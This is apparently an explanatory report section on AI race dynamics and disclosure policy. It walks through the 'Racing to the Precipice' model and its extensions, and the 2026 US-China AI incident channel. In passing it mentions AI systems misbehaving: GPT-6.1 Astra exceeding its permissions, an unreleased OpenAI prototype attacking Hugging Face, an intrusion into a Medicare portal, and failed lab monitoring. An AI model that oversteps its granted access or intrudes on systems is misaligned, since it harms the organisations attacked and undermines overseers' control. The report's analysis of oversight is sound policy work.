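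"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The flaws that two researchers found at OpenAI show that a small team can still be useful, but if it reports no problems in a part of the company it never examined, readers can't conclude that there are none.

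Labs also choose what outside inspectors see. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will study, and a company with worse practices can invite no one. If evaluators can publish a list of what they were refused, outsiders at least know where to look next. An agency with the power to demand documents, such as the European Commission's AI Office, could use that list to write its questions.

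## A model of a race in which more information raises the danger

Anthropic left evidence out of METR's November study, arguing that competitors could learn from it how to speed up. Merely learning how far ahead or behind they are may also lead competitors to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which this happens.

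### The teams and their choices

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that AI can succeed or cause a disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
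| µ | The highest possible capability |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 to 1 |
| x | A team's own capability, if the team knows it |
| Δ | The gap in capability between the two best teams |

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

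Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, skill will usually decide the race, but if µ is 0.1, a weak team can easily win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues compare the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a team takes full precautions wherever a formula in the second column gives a higher value.

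| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ en | 1 − µ ÷ en, or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x ÷ (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)<sup>n</sup> ÷ [(n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>] |
| Everyone's | Δ ÷ e | 1 − µ ÷ [e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)<sup>n+1</sup> ÷ [e(n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>] |

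### Why a close rival leads a team to cut safety

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

If neither team knows even its own capability, each expects to win half the time. Suppose both start with full precautions. If A gives up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005. Since a win is worth 1 more to A than a loss, this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But A would have won half the time anyway, and the missing precautions make those wins worth 0.01 less, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams keep full precautions.

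If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x ÷ 2. A team with a capability of 0.4 has only a 20 per cent chance of facing a weaker rival. Because it will seldom win, it will seldom face the consequences of skipping precautions, so it takes the risk of choosing a safety level of 0.2. A team near the top of the range takes nearly full precautions. The danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak, because the winner will have taken few precautions.

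Now suppose both teams know that A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 1.3. With full precautions, A would win by 0.5 to 0.3. B can overtake A by lowering its safety to 0.79, which raises its score to 0.51. Losing is worth nothing to B, so it prefers the 79 per cent chance of success it would then have. A responds by lowering its own safety to 0.98, B goes down to 0.77, and so on until B has no precautions left and a score of 1.3. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.2, and in the model the stronger team wins a tie. A therefore wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

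The same reasoning gives the formula for any level of enmity. If A wins with safety s, B gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, B must accept a safety level of s − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to gain. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ ÷ e

so A is secure only if its safety is no higher than Δ ÷ e. With an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, A could keep a safety level of 0.4.

When the capability gap is large, the same knowledge makes the race safer. If A has a capability of 1.8 and B has 0.4, B cannot catch up even if it takes no precautions, so A can be completely safe and still win.

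| Chance of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals (1.5 and 1.3) | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Distant rivals (1.8 and 0.4) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Full information does worse on average because three quarters of random pairs are close enough for the leader to cut safety.

Both the percentages and the ranking of the last two columns depend on the chosen numbers. With e and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the three averages are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. So in a race among five labs, the number of labs may matter much more than what they know about each other.

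The safest condition is also unattainable. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to it, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now measure their own progress constantly, so the practical choice is between the other two conditions.

### The assumptions behind the result

Armstrong and colleagues left regulators out of the model, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding one. Suppose a regulator in the close race above can check both teams and stop any team with a safety level below 0.5. B's best possible score is then 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which A can match with a safety level of 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent, and a minimum safety level of 0.8 would reduce it to zero. The regulator needs to know how safe each team is but does not have to tell either team anything about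 the other.

The teams also cannot make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is within certain limits. The two sides would presumably have to know the gap to agree on terms, so in this case information about a rival could make the race safer.

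The model's single prize gives each competitor a strong reason to avoid losing. This assumption fits the commercial race of 2026 poorly, because the lead changed hands within a month and companies that lost it kept their customers. It would fit better if the first lab to automate its research could gain a permanent lead, as OpenBrain hopes to do in *AI 2027* when it is two months ahead.

Precautions probably also slow labs down less than the model implies. For example, stopping GPT-6.1 Astra from exceeding its permissions would have made it safer and easier to sell. But some precautions do slow a lab down, such as pausing a training run for two weeks to improve monitoring.

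### What changes when luck matters

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, A's chance of beating B is

exp(m × k<sub>A</sub>) ÷ [exp(m × k<sub>A</sub>) + exp(m × k<sub>B</sub>)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, as in the original model.

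Suppose two teams are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety. That team's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent if m is 1, but to 73 per cent if m is 10. Close rivals therefore have little reason to cut corners when m is low and the race depends mostly on luck. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

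They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was willing to spend far more on winning. If AI follows this pattern, disclosing capabilities is most useful early and becomes more dangerous near the end. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Labs can now predict some gains from training, which suggests decisiveness is rising, but they still cannot predict which abilities will appear.

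Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Every team then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of them but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems closer to the events of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI prototype attacked Hugging Face.

The size of the gap can have a different effect in other models. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A bitter rival that has fallen far behind may take big risks, whereas in the original model it gives up.

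### When secrecy makes rivals look stronger

In the original model, a team that cannot see its rival's capability still knows the correct odds of each level. But real governments and companies may assume the worst. If A has a capability of 1.8 and wrongly believes that B has 1.7, A will cut its safety to 0.1 and run a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If A knew that B had only 0.4, it would take full precautions.

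Something like this happened in the 1950s, in one of four historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model.

| Level of risk taken | Capable leader close | Capable leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High: the missile race |
| Capabilities public | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

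In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Similarly, Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

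Both cases support the argument against secrecy, but they also show that argument's limits. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. Accurate information may need to arrive before a programme has its own budget and supporters.

Disclosure will not remove every misunderstanding. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If a lab announces a large increase in computing power for safety tests, its rivals may notice the increase and overlook its purpose.

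### What to disclose, and to whom

The models cover only information about capabilities. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates openness about capabilities from openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques and goals. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good for both present and future generations. But he also worries that openness could worsen a race by leading competitors to accept more risk for faster progress. Bostrom co-wrote the 2013 paper, so his worry is not independent support for it.

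In the model, sharing a safety technique means precautions slow a team down less, while sharing source code narrows the gap between teams. If the leader, A, published code that raised B's capability from 0.4 to 1.6, against A's 1.8, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 80 per cent.

The effect of information about capabilities also depends on who receives it:

- **Rivals** can respond by changing their own precautions. They are likely to cut them if the race is close and decisive, and may relax if it is not.
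- **A regulator** that receives the information in confidence can act on it without alerting rivals. This lowers the risk only if the regulator can enforce a minimum level of safety. California's confidential summaries go to an agency that cannot.
- **The public** includes the rivals, so publication has the same effect on the race as telling them. It also lets outside researchers, customers and voters put pressure on a lab to be safer.

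The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest for details that would change a rival's plans, such as the score of an unreleased model. It is weak for news that a lab's monitoring failed, because rivals would learn little from it about how close the race is. Shared limits on training, such as those OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, could set a minimum safety level without a regulator, but each lab would need evidence that the others were complying.

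Secrecy also does less to reduce the danger if rivals already know roughly where they stand, because publishing that information would then mainly inform the public and governments.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

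An alert about an accident gives a rival different information from a score. It could prevent retaliation by showing that an intrusion was unintended, but it might also reveal how well the sender's models can hack. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These methods are safety techniques, which Bostrom thinks are probably good to share.

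Many details of the channel were still undecided, or at least unpublished. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. On 17 November, 53 days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

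Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led the first round of the China-US AI dialogue in September, and the two sides scheduled the next for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place.

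The race between the two countries resembles the dangerous version of the model in several ways. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)), which closely matches the model's single-prize assumption. He had also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026)), which leaves nobody to enforce a minimum level of safety on both countries.

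Each government can share over the channel only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. If the portal in the Medicare case had been Chinese, for example, a hotline could not have shortened OpenAI's delays in noticing and reporting the intrusion. Chinese officials might have found the intruder first and asked whether it was an attack, and U.S. officials would have had to wait for OpenAI to search its records.
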